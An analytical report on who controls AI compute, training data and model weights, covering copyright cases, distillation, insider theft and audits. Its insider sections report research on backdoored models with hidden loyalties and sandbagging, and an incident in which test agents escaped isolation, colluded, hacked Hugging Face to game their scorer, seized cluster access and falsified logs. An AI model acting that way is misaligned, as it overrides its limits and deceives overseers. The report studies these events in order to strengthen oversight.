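Meanwhile, the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. By the time an open-weight model matches today's best, the largest data centre may have twice its current compute. In their argument about "meek" models, Gundlach and colleagues predict that the gap in quality will eventually shrink anyway, but one measurement in October can't show whether it is shrinking.

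Small developers can sometimes get strong results by preparing their training data carefully. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, performs similarly to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this by cleaning and selecting the training data. However, Grok 4 dates from 2025, and matching an older model on a few tests is much easier than matching the current leaders.

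#### Who leads, and who gets used

Customers who want the best models have a limited choice. In mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On software engineering, Fable led Astra 167 to 164. A customer who dislikes one company's prices can switch to the other and lose little performance.

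But all three models come from two companies, so the lead could change every month without giving anyone else more control. Both companies also rent compute from many of the same cloud companies, including Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. If one of these had a serious failure or decided to favour its own models, it could affect both developers at once.

The number of people who use open-weight models is harder to establish. Epoch AI suggests that demand for them may be surging but doesn't give their share of total use. A company that sells access to many models can count its own customers' requests, but that count misses anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private server. Download counts are a poor substitute, because a single downloaded copy may never be used or may serve a million customers.

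There is better evidence that ownership of chips is spreading a little. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to customers outside the five big companies grew faster than its sales to the five, which accounted for slightly over 50% of its data-centre revenue. About 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 came from what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that have support from governments outside the United States and usually belong to companies. Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as the main locations. Dozens of smaller cloud companies also buy its chips, though CoreWeave cites an estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 combined in the United States and Europe.

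### Measurements that would show whether control is narrowing

The most useful single number would be OpenAI and Anthropic's share of all working compute, measured every few months. If it passes 40% by mid-2028, Epoch AI's illustration was about right. If it stays near 20%, other users of compute are keeping up. The count should separate out the servers on which Microsoft, Amazon and others host the two companies' models, because the developers gain influence from customers who use the models there but don't control the machines.

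For models, how far others trail the leaders matters more than the ranking. Researchers would need to track this lag across many abilities, including biology and AI research, and compare open models with the ones that developers use internally. They can't see the gap between open and internal models from ordinary benchmark results, but evaluators such as METR, who work inside Anthropic, may be able to. A lag that grew from six months to twelve would be strong evidence of growing concentration, even if several companies still took turns in first place.

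Outsiders would also have to know where the chips are. By September 2026, Epoch AI had mapped only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, using satellite images and building permits.

Lease terms may be the most important evidence of who controls compute, and the hardest to get. SpaceX has a great deal of power over a competitor if it can end Anthropic's lease at a month's notice, but Anthropic has most of an owner's control if it has a firm right to the chips for many years. A chip count would be the same in both cases, and the companies keep most of the terms private.

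## Who can obtain and withhold training data

Two developers can train on the same novel at the same time, so market shares measure control of data much less well than control of compute. To control data, someone has to stop others from copying it or run a source that keeps producing more. Authors and publishers are trying to stop the copying, but American courts disagree about whether they can forbid training at all. A company with a popular chatbot has a source of new data because running the service produces it.

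### The public web and books

Anyone with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, can collect the public web. A site's owner can ask crawler operators to stay away, but they may ignore the request. The owner can also put the pages behind a login. Neither step recovers the copies others have already made. The non-profit Common Crawl has given away copies of billions of pages for more than a decade, so a new developer can still get much of the old web, even if newer pages are closed.

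Anthropic downloaded more than 7 million books from pirate sites, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, and also bought and scanned printed books. Three authors sued the company. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that lets people use protected works without permission. He also ruled that keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use.

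If other courts follow Judge Alsup, an author who sells a book can't stop a developer who buys a copy from training on it. A million used books at $10 each would cost $10 million, not counting scanning, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

Other judges have been less favourable to AI developers. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar suit, *Kadrey v. Meta*, but warned that training would not be fair use "in many circumstances" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence*). He thought that a model's output might flood the market for the original works, but that the authors suing Meta had not produced enough evidence of this. A case table by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) lists a trial on other issues in the suit and no immediate appeal of the fair-use ruling.

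In September 2026, the first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had wanted to license summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused, so ROSS trained a rival search tool on memos that a third party had built from the summaries. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that the court counted harm both to Westlaw and to a potential market for licensing the summaries as training data. The argument about the licensing market could help almost any publisher. It is also rather circular, because developers will pay for training licences mainly if the law requires them.

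ROSS's tool only returned existing passages, and the court distinguished it from models that write new text. The court also counted it against ROSS that the company could have trained on the court decisions themselves, which were free. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the judges: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." A chatbot developer might argue that it has no free substitute for modern novels or newspapers.

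The largest open case is in New York, where news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The case involves 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial, and he had not ruled by early November. The US government supports the developers and told the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

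OpenAI also says its models rarely repeat articles. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The count comes from one side of the case, and it would matter more in a dispute about outputs than in one about whether OpenAI could copy the articles for training.

Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing on 21 October, they said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months. Judge Eumi Lee questioned whether this threatened their market and did not rule that day. Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* that on 4 November a federal judge in California dismissed claims over a further 20,000 songs, but that the publishers may amend them and try again.

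### What $1.5 billion paid for

Anthropic settled the authors' suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the number of works as 482,460, or about $3,100 each. Lawyers' fees and costs take roughly $122 million, leaving about $2,850 per work for authors and publishers to divide. The settlement covers only books that met certain registration rules and appear on an agreed list. Owners of the other pirated books keep whatever claims they had.

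The settlement released Anthropic from claims about downloading and copying the listed books up to 25 August 2025. Rightsholders can still sue over Claude's output, or over anything Anthropic has done since that date. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training, as stated in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) by Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms that represented the authors.

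Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, along with every copy made from them. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) puts the deadline at 30 days after final judgment, or after Anthropic no longer has to preserve the files as evidence. Anthropic must then certify the destruction in writing. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the settlement, which could delay the destruction and certification.

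The settlement did not affect the trained models. One objector wanted Anthropic to delete them, but the court replied that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic stated that it had used no part of either library to train any model it had released commercially. Outsiders can't easily check that statement, and it doesn't cover models that Anthropic never released.

### Licensed archives

Publishers have much more power over an archive that was never public. Nobody can crawl a newspaper's unpublished photographs or a company's engineering records, so the owner can set a price or refuse to sell. EFF, a digital-rights group, says OpenAI and Google have made multimillion-dollar deals with Reddit, the Wall Street Journal and others. It values the market for training licences at $2.5 billion, but argues that developers almost certainly don't need licences for such material.

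Owners of training data can license it to every buyer or to only one. If an archive's owner sells to five developers, none of them gains an advantage over the other four. An exclusive licence would give one developer the power to exclude others from the material, even though it had created none of it.

Court victories for authors could therefore take some power away from developers as a group while concentrating the rest among fewer of them. The settlement cost Anthropic 18 days of sales at its early-2026 revenue of about $30 billion a year. A start-up paying the same amount per book for a million books would owe about $3 billion. Piracy settlements are a poor guide to licence prices, but any flat fee hurts small developers more.

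People can also bargain over their data as a group. Garrido-Merchán describes data cooperatives, which members own as they would a credit union, and data trusts, whose trustees must act for the people the data describes. Some groups might use federated learning, in which each member trains a shared model on its own machines and sends back only the changes to the model. Hospitals could build a model this way without giving a developer their patients' files.

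### Conversations and work records

A developer's servers store what people ask its models, which answers they reject and how they correct them. When an AI agent repairs software, it leaves a record of every command it tried and whether the program worked at the end. These records aren't on the web, so a rival has to attract its own users or buy a company that has some, as SpaceX did with Cursor.

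Users have some control over training data. OpenAI, for example, trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out, and does not train on business customers' data by default. Users can usually download their chat history and give it to another company, but a rival would have to persuade millions of people to do so to build a comparable collection.

Courts can order a company to hand over user records without anyone's consent. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to turn over 20 million user logs in the New York case, Law360 reports. The publishers received the logs as evidence and OpenAI kept its own copy, so the order did little to reduce OpenAI's advantage over other developers, but it meant the company could not promise its users complete secrecy.

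### Practice tasks and model outputs

Developers increasingly train models on tasks they have built themselves, such as mathematics problems with known answers or broken programs with tests that check whether the model has fixed them. The model tries each task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A company can keep its tasks secret, but competitors can write their own. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in January 2025 that it had raised one model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71% with this method alone, showing the model no worked solutions at that stage.

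A developer can also learn from a competitor's model through distillation. It sends the model, known as the teacher, a large number of prompts and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. For each saved answer the student tries to minimise this quantity:

loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that the student gives to the answer's first word, *p*<sub>2</sub> to the second word given the first, and so on. (Models actually work with pieces of words.) A word with a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the word adds 0.7. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions as the teacher would, even though its developer has never seen the teacher's weights.

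Besides answering questions, the teacher can write out its reasoning step by step, create new practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

#### The accusations of February 2026

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese companies used Claude's outputs to train their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got access through resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. When it banned one account, another replaced it.

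| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, coding, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions |

Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

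None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic described its methods but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take much of its account on trust. Anthropic also has an interest in making the accusation, because it competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on chips. Even so, the details are specific enough that a false accusation would have been risky.

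The evidence that distillation explains Chinese progress is much weaker. Anthropic claims that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it doesn't compare a model trained with Claude's outputs to one trained without them. If an average exchange contained 1,000 word-pieces, the total would be about 16 billion, roughly a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but it could be plenty for the final stages of training. DeepSeek had earlier used about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model to teach smaller models to reason.

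Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a developer uses its own model as the teacher, but objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms. It probably couldn't rely on copyright, because American law doesn't protect text without a human author. Anthropic therefore relies on contracts to stop others from training on Claude's answers, while defending its own training on other people's books as fair use.

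Contracts are hard to enforce against a company in China. Axios reported that by July the Trump administration was considering sanctions on laboratories accused of distillation. The Commerce Department's measures in November concerned chips, but a laboratory can buy Claude's answers from a reseller without owning or renting restricted chips. Anthropic thinks chip controls still help, because large-scale distillation also takes compute.

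For now, a developer mostly has to protect its outputs by itself. It can verify customers, look for suspicious patterns and hide the model's detailed reasoning. The only complete protection is to sell no access, which would create the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues fear.

### Data that governments hold

Governments hold medical records, tax returns and the results of decades of weapons and energy research. Some public data is open to everyone. For example, Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast on 39 years of data from a European forecasting centre, which any competitor can also download.

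Officials decide who gets the remaining data. The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It requires the Energy Department to build a platform for training scientific models on federal datasets, subject to rules on secrecy, privacy and intellectual property. That December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Such an agreement doesn't by itself entitle a company to any particular dataset, but companies already working with the department are well placed to request access.

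Using personal records requires firmer legal authority. For example, researchers in London trained a model named Foresight to predict patients' future health, using records of about 57 million people with names and other identifying details removed. The National Health Service (NHS) had collected the records that came from family doctors under powers meant for COVID-19 research. In 2025 doctors' representatives complained that nobody had consulted them about training an AI model, and NHS England paused the project that June. It could do so easily because the researchers trained the model inside its own secure system. If it had sent them a copy of the records, it would have had to rely on them to stop.

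### Whether exclusive data secures a lasting lead

A company with more users collects more records of what its models get wrong. It can use those records to improve its next model, which attracts more users. If this loop is strong, the leader will stay ahead even after its competitors have bought as many chips.

Withholding ordinary copyrighted text doesn't seem to stop developers from training capable small models. In 2025 a group led by the non-profit EleutherAI trained two small models, named Comma, only on openly licensed and public-domain text. They performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which had used similar amounts of compute and a lot of copyrighted material. But those Llama models date from 2023, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a frontier model.

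Synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model, can also make up for some of the data a developer lacks. Microsoft trained its phi-4 model largely on such data in 2024, and phi-4 beat its main teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on several science and mathematics tests. But Microsoft still needed a good teacher, and had one through its partnership with OpenAI. OLMo's developers, who publish their training data, also used reasoning written by other companies' models.

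This makes GLM-5.3's short lag behind the best closed models hard to interpret. Public data and tasks that developers create themselves may be nearly enough to keep up, or open models may keep up partly by training on the closed models' outputs. In the second case, a leading developer that blocked this distillation could pull further ahead.

Exclusive records probably matter most where answers can't be checked automatically. A computer can test a program in seconds, so any developer can generate plenty of training data for programming. It is harder to test automatically whether a legal strategy was wise or a manager handled a dispute well, so a record of what experts accepted and corrected in such cases might be very valuable.

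A developer could test whether its users' records give it a lasting lead by training two copies of a model with the same compute, one with those records and one with public and synthetic data in their place. It would then give both copies new tasks, including some that only human experts could grade. If the first copy did much better, and a rival without the records still couldn't match it a year later, that would be strong evidence of a lasting lead. METR would be an obvious judge for such a test at Anthropic, but its agreement with the company excludes user data, so Anthropic would have to run the comparison itself and let METR examine the results.

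## What insiders can do

An insider is a person or AI agent whose position in an organisation gives access to weights, training or internal models. Insiders already have access to assets that a rival would have to buy, imitate or steal. They could copy the weights, use a model that the public can't, or change what the next model learns to do, but few can do all three. A data-centre technician may be able to reach the machines that hold a model but has no say in its training. A chief executive may never touch the files but can tell other people what to do with them.

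### Copying the weights

The usual scale for security against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by the research institute RAND. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
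| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The Chinese intelligence operation that Aschenbrenner fears would be a level 5 attack. The table puts insiders at level 3, but a spy agency can bribe, threaten or plant an employee. A developer that could stop an engineer acting alone might fail to stop one with an agency's help.

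*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND considered it "currently not feasible" to protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers.

Passwords and firewalls don't keep out the people who train a model, repair it and run it for customers. They log in with their own accounts, so a theft may look like ordinary work until the weights have been taken. RAND advised developers to give fewer people access to the weights, set up programmes to detect threats from staff, and have outsiders stage mock attacks. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, but that this would probably become rarer.

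A developer can also limit how fast data leaves its network. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte of weights takes:

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>7</sup> bits per second = 8 × 10<sup>5</sup> seconds

That is a little over nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. It does not protect against someone with physical access to the machines.

#### What Linwei Ding took

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, carried out the best-documented recent theft by an AI insider. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he took confidential files about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The theft did not involve model weights. Prosecutors first alleged that he took more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China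 startup* reports that a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded his own company in China to develop systems for training large models. He was still working at Google in December 2023, seven months after taking the last files.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found that prosecutors hadn't proved Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

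Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing. The State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) puts the network at five Chinese entities.

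Another former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a confidential document about the company's self-driving cars. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving the sentence.

The two convictions show that valuable secrets include much more than weights. Ding took technical know-how, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a person can give away some research ideas in a brief conversation or by letting someone see a screen. Even a company that secures its weights can't stop researchers from remembering what they learned when they move to a competitor. Two convictions can't show how often insiders steal, since nobody can count the thefts that go unnoticed.

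#### What developers say about their own security

In May 2025, Anthropic said more than 100 security controls protected its Claude Opus 4 model. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and the network limited outgoing data. But Anthropic's security standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders or employees working secretly for a state. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) to tighten control over access to its weights.

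Outsiders have confirmed little of this. Commercial auditors certify that companies follow general security standards, but there seems to be no published outside test showing which attackers on RAND's scale a frontier developer could stop. Level 5 is still a goal, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it, covering staff, buildings, hardware and software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first revision of a technical standard for that level, describes defences that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states.

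### Using models that the public lacks

Someone who can use a powerful model at work doesn't need to steal it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months only the company's staff, partners and chosen testers could use the model.

Some models never reach the public. OpenAI says the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was similar in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

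Staff may also face fewer restrictions than customers. In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. A public model's refusals are therefore weak evidence of what employees can get from the same weights.

An executive can also decide how many chips a private project gets. By Epoch AI's estimate, one percent of the compute Anthropic was using in December 2025 was equivalent to 11,900 H100 chips. The same number of H200s, which are about as fast but have more memory, would fill nearly 1,500 eight-chip servers, each able to hold a trillion-parameter model. A project of that size might pass for ordinary research unless somebody recorded who was using the servers and why.

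Few outsiders can see such records, though METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic may be able to. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries don't have to list who used a model or what they asked it to do. Customers usually learn about a model when it launches, and the announcement seldom includes the date staff began using it.

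### Changing what a model learns to do

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who had different levels of access and didn't know the objective, to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) recounts that asking the model directly failed under realistic conditions, but tools that examine a model's internal calculations could recover the objective.

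That experiment used one model with one hidden objective. Anthropic has since built AI agents to do similar investigations and describes them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many different prompts, raised this to 58%. Both figures are higher than they would otherwise be because the agent could make ten guesses per attempt. For the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was only 22%.

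#### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger came closer to the case Davidson and his colleagues fear by training three small models to secretly favour a particular politician. When a user with extreme views proposed harmful action that would help the politician, the models encouraged it in about 70% of conversations. Otherwise they nearly always behaved normally.

Auditors who didn't know the politician's name never detected the loyalty with standard questioning techniques, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When they knew the name, the most successful technique detected it in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

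Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight came from the harmful set, the model gave seven conversations the worst rating, and five of them came from that set. When only one in 32 came from the harmful set, the model gave three conversations the worst rating, and one of them was harmful.

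The size of the sample matters a great deal. If a fraction *p* of the training examples is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one example in 32 is harmful, a sample of 100 has a 96% chance of including a harmful one. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is under 10%, and an auditor would need about 3,000 examples to reach 95%. The auditor also has to choose the sample, since a dishonest company would choose a clean one. Someone also has to recognise the harmful example, which may be difficult if a skilled attacker has made it look innocent.

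These models were small, and a loyalty in a frontier model could be easier or harder to find. But other results give some reason for pessimism. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues report that auditors misjudged most of the models in a contest where a rival team had trained some of them to hide their abilities.

Human auditors can still catch sabotage that automated summaries miss. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. A researcher with an automated auditing tool classified all five correctly within two hours. The tool's summaries and scores revealed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts. This was a fairly easy test, since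 nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and both the auditor and the models came from Anthropic.

### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent with access to company systems can misuse that access without instruction from a person. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, during tests of how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. The tests had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those 198 were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions.

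*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, seemingly mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. Agents later also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

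Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. But the people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise that the agents were communicating, and the company resumed testing after repairs. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and the company connected the two events the next day.

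The records were not completely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but a false entry can also mislead human investigators.

The outside investigation had limits too. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI without payment from the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted.

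METR thinks future investigators should be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The same access would also help an auditor who suspected a person of misusing a model.

### Which checks survive a powerful insider

Most security measures rely on the person in charge being honest. The table gives a rough judgement of how well five common checks would work against different insiders.

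| Check | Employee or AI agent | Chief executive | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | Strong if they judge independently | Weak if both report to the chief executive | Weak if officials can give both of them orders |
| Logs of who did what | Strong if the insider can't edit them and someone reads them | Useful if an outside body has a copy | Useful if courts or legislators can get them |
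| Splitting duties between teams | Strong while people do most of the work | Weak, because every team has the same boss | Fair if independent agencies share the duties |
| Outside audit | Useful, but it may come too late | Strong if the company can't restrict or end it | Weak without support from courts or legislators |
| Whistleblower protection | Useful if colleagues notice something | Strong if staff can report outside the company | Weak where secrecy laws apply |

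Two-person approval depends on the approvers making different mistakes. Suppose each would let through one bad request in 20. If they judge independently, both will approve a bad request with probability:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

That is one request in 400. If both approvers would give in to the same manager, the second adds almost no protection. Two copies of one AI model could be an especially bad pair of approvers. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents active on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went along with it anyway.

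A developer could protect its logs with digital fingerprints like those Forethought proposes for weights, and send a new one to an outside body every hour. That would expose a chief executive who later had an entry deleted. It wouldn't reveal an entry that was false when an agent wrote it, so the developer should also record activity with a separate system that agents can't reach.

If separate teams handle training, data preparation and testing, a rogue employee needs accomplices. This protects less against a chief executive, who can replace the heads of all three teams. Outside auditors are more useful in that case, but only if a contract or law prevents the company from dismissing them. Anything METR publishes about Anthropic could alert the company's board, its customers or a regulator.

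Whistleblowers can act without the chief executive's cooperation, but they need to know what is happening and be able to bear the consequences. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after journalists revealed them. SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something odd in the training data may not qualify, though other employment laws may offer protection.

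#### When the government is the insider

If government officials ordered a developer to provide an unrestricted model and classified the order, an employee who told a journalist about it could go to prison. Auditors without security clearance might never learn that the model existed. Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, have clearance, but President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

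A president can also pardon an insider, as Trump pardoned Levandowski, though a federal pardon doesn't prevent a state prosecution or a civil lawsuit. The best remaining checks are people the president can't dismiss, such as judges and legislators with access to classified records. Davidson's proposal that two developers inspect each other's models could also help, unless the government has given both the same orders.

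### Testing the checks

A developer could test how well it protects its weights by having testers try to steal a harmless decoy file. The testers would have the same access as real employees, and the security staff wouldn't know when to expect them. If the company caught every attempt in *n* independent tests, the true rate of missed attempts could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. Catching all of 30 attempts would therefore be consistent with missing one theft in ten, and catching all of 300 with missing one in a hundred. Some of the testers should be AI agents working in a copy of the company's systems that has no connection to the outside world.

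The board could test the company's checks on its chief executive with an unannounced drill, in which the chief executive asks staff for an unrestricted model and a large block of chips without giving a valid reason. The company would pass if staff refused, or if an outside auditor heard about the request before the work began. It would clearly fail if everyone complied, even if its written rules were excellent.

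Methods for detecting hidden loyalties need a blind test on a model as capable as the developer's best. One team would plant loyalties in some copies and leave others clean, and outside auditors would try to tell them apart, both with and without access to the training data. The results should include how often the auditors flag clean copies, because an auditor who flags every copy will find every planted loyalty. If the auditors had helped design the loyalties, finding them would prove little.

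To check internal use, auditors would need the date staff first used each model, a list of people with unrestricted access and a record of the chips each project received. They could compare the chip records with bills from the cloud companies, which a chief executive would find harder to alter than the developer's own records. Legislators could similarly test a government agency by asking for its logs of a classified model and seeing how long it takes to produce them.

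## Which transfers can be undone

A company that catches an employee copying its model weights can close the employee's account in minutes, but it may never find every copy. Most other transfers are easier to reverse. The table ranks transfers from easiest to hardest to reverse, by who could reverse them, how quickly, and how much of the transfer would remain afterward. The order is rough, and the middle rows could change places in some cases.

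| Transfer | Who can undo it | How long it takes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The company that runs the model | Minutes | Answers that customers have saved |
| Rented compute | The data centre's operator | Minutes, unless a contract or rule allows longer | Models the tenant has trained |
| Shares | The owner, by selling; sometimes a court | Days if the shares are listed, years in a lawsuit | Decisions made with the votes |
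| Mergers | The companies, usually on an authority's order | Months or years | Knowledge and technology the buyer has absorbed |
| Exported chips | The seller or a licensing authority before delivery; afterwards, mainly the government where the chips are | Days before delivery, often never afterwards | Work done on the chips |
| Copied data | Everyone who holds a copy | Weeks or months, for holders a court can reach | Trained models and hidden copies |
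| Leaked weights | Police or a court, if they find the thief in time | Days, if at all | Any copy they miss |
| Published weights | Nobody | Never | Everything |

Whoever can undo a transfer keeps much of the control. A government that wants independence from American companies should therefore prefer the transfers near the bottom of the table, and the US government has reason to prefer the ones near the top.

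### Access and rented chips

A provider can cut off hosted access quickly because the model never left its servers. For example, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 model for all customers at once in June. But a provider can't take back the answers it has already sent. If Anthropic is right that Chinese companies collected 16 million exchanges with Claude, closing the accounts didn't delete the exchanges those companies had saved.

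A tenant that loses access to rented chips likewise keeps any model it has trained and copied elsewhere. The American government spent years deciding whether to treat such rentals as exports. In October 2023 it barred shipments of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule didn't expressly mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres opened there to serve Chinese customers.

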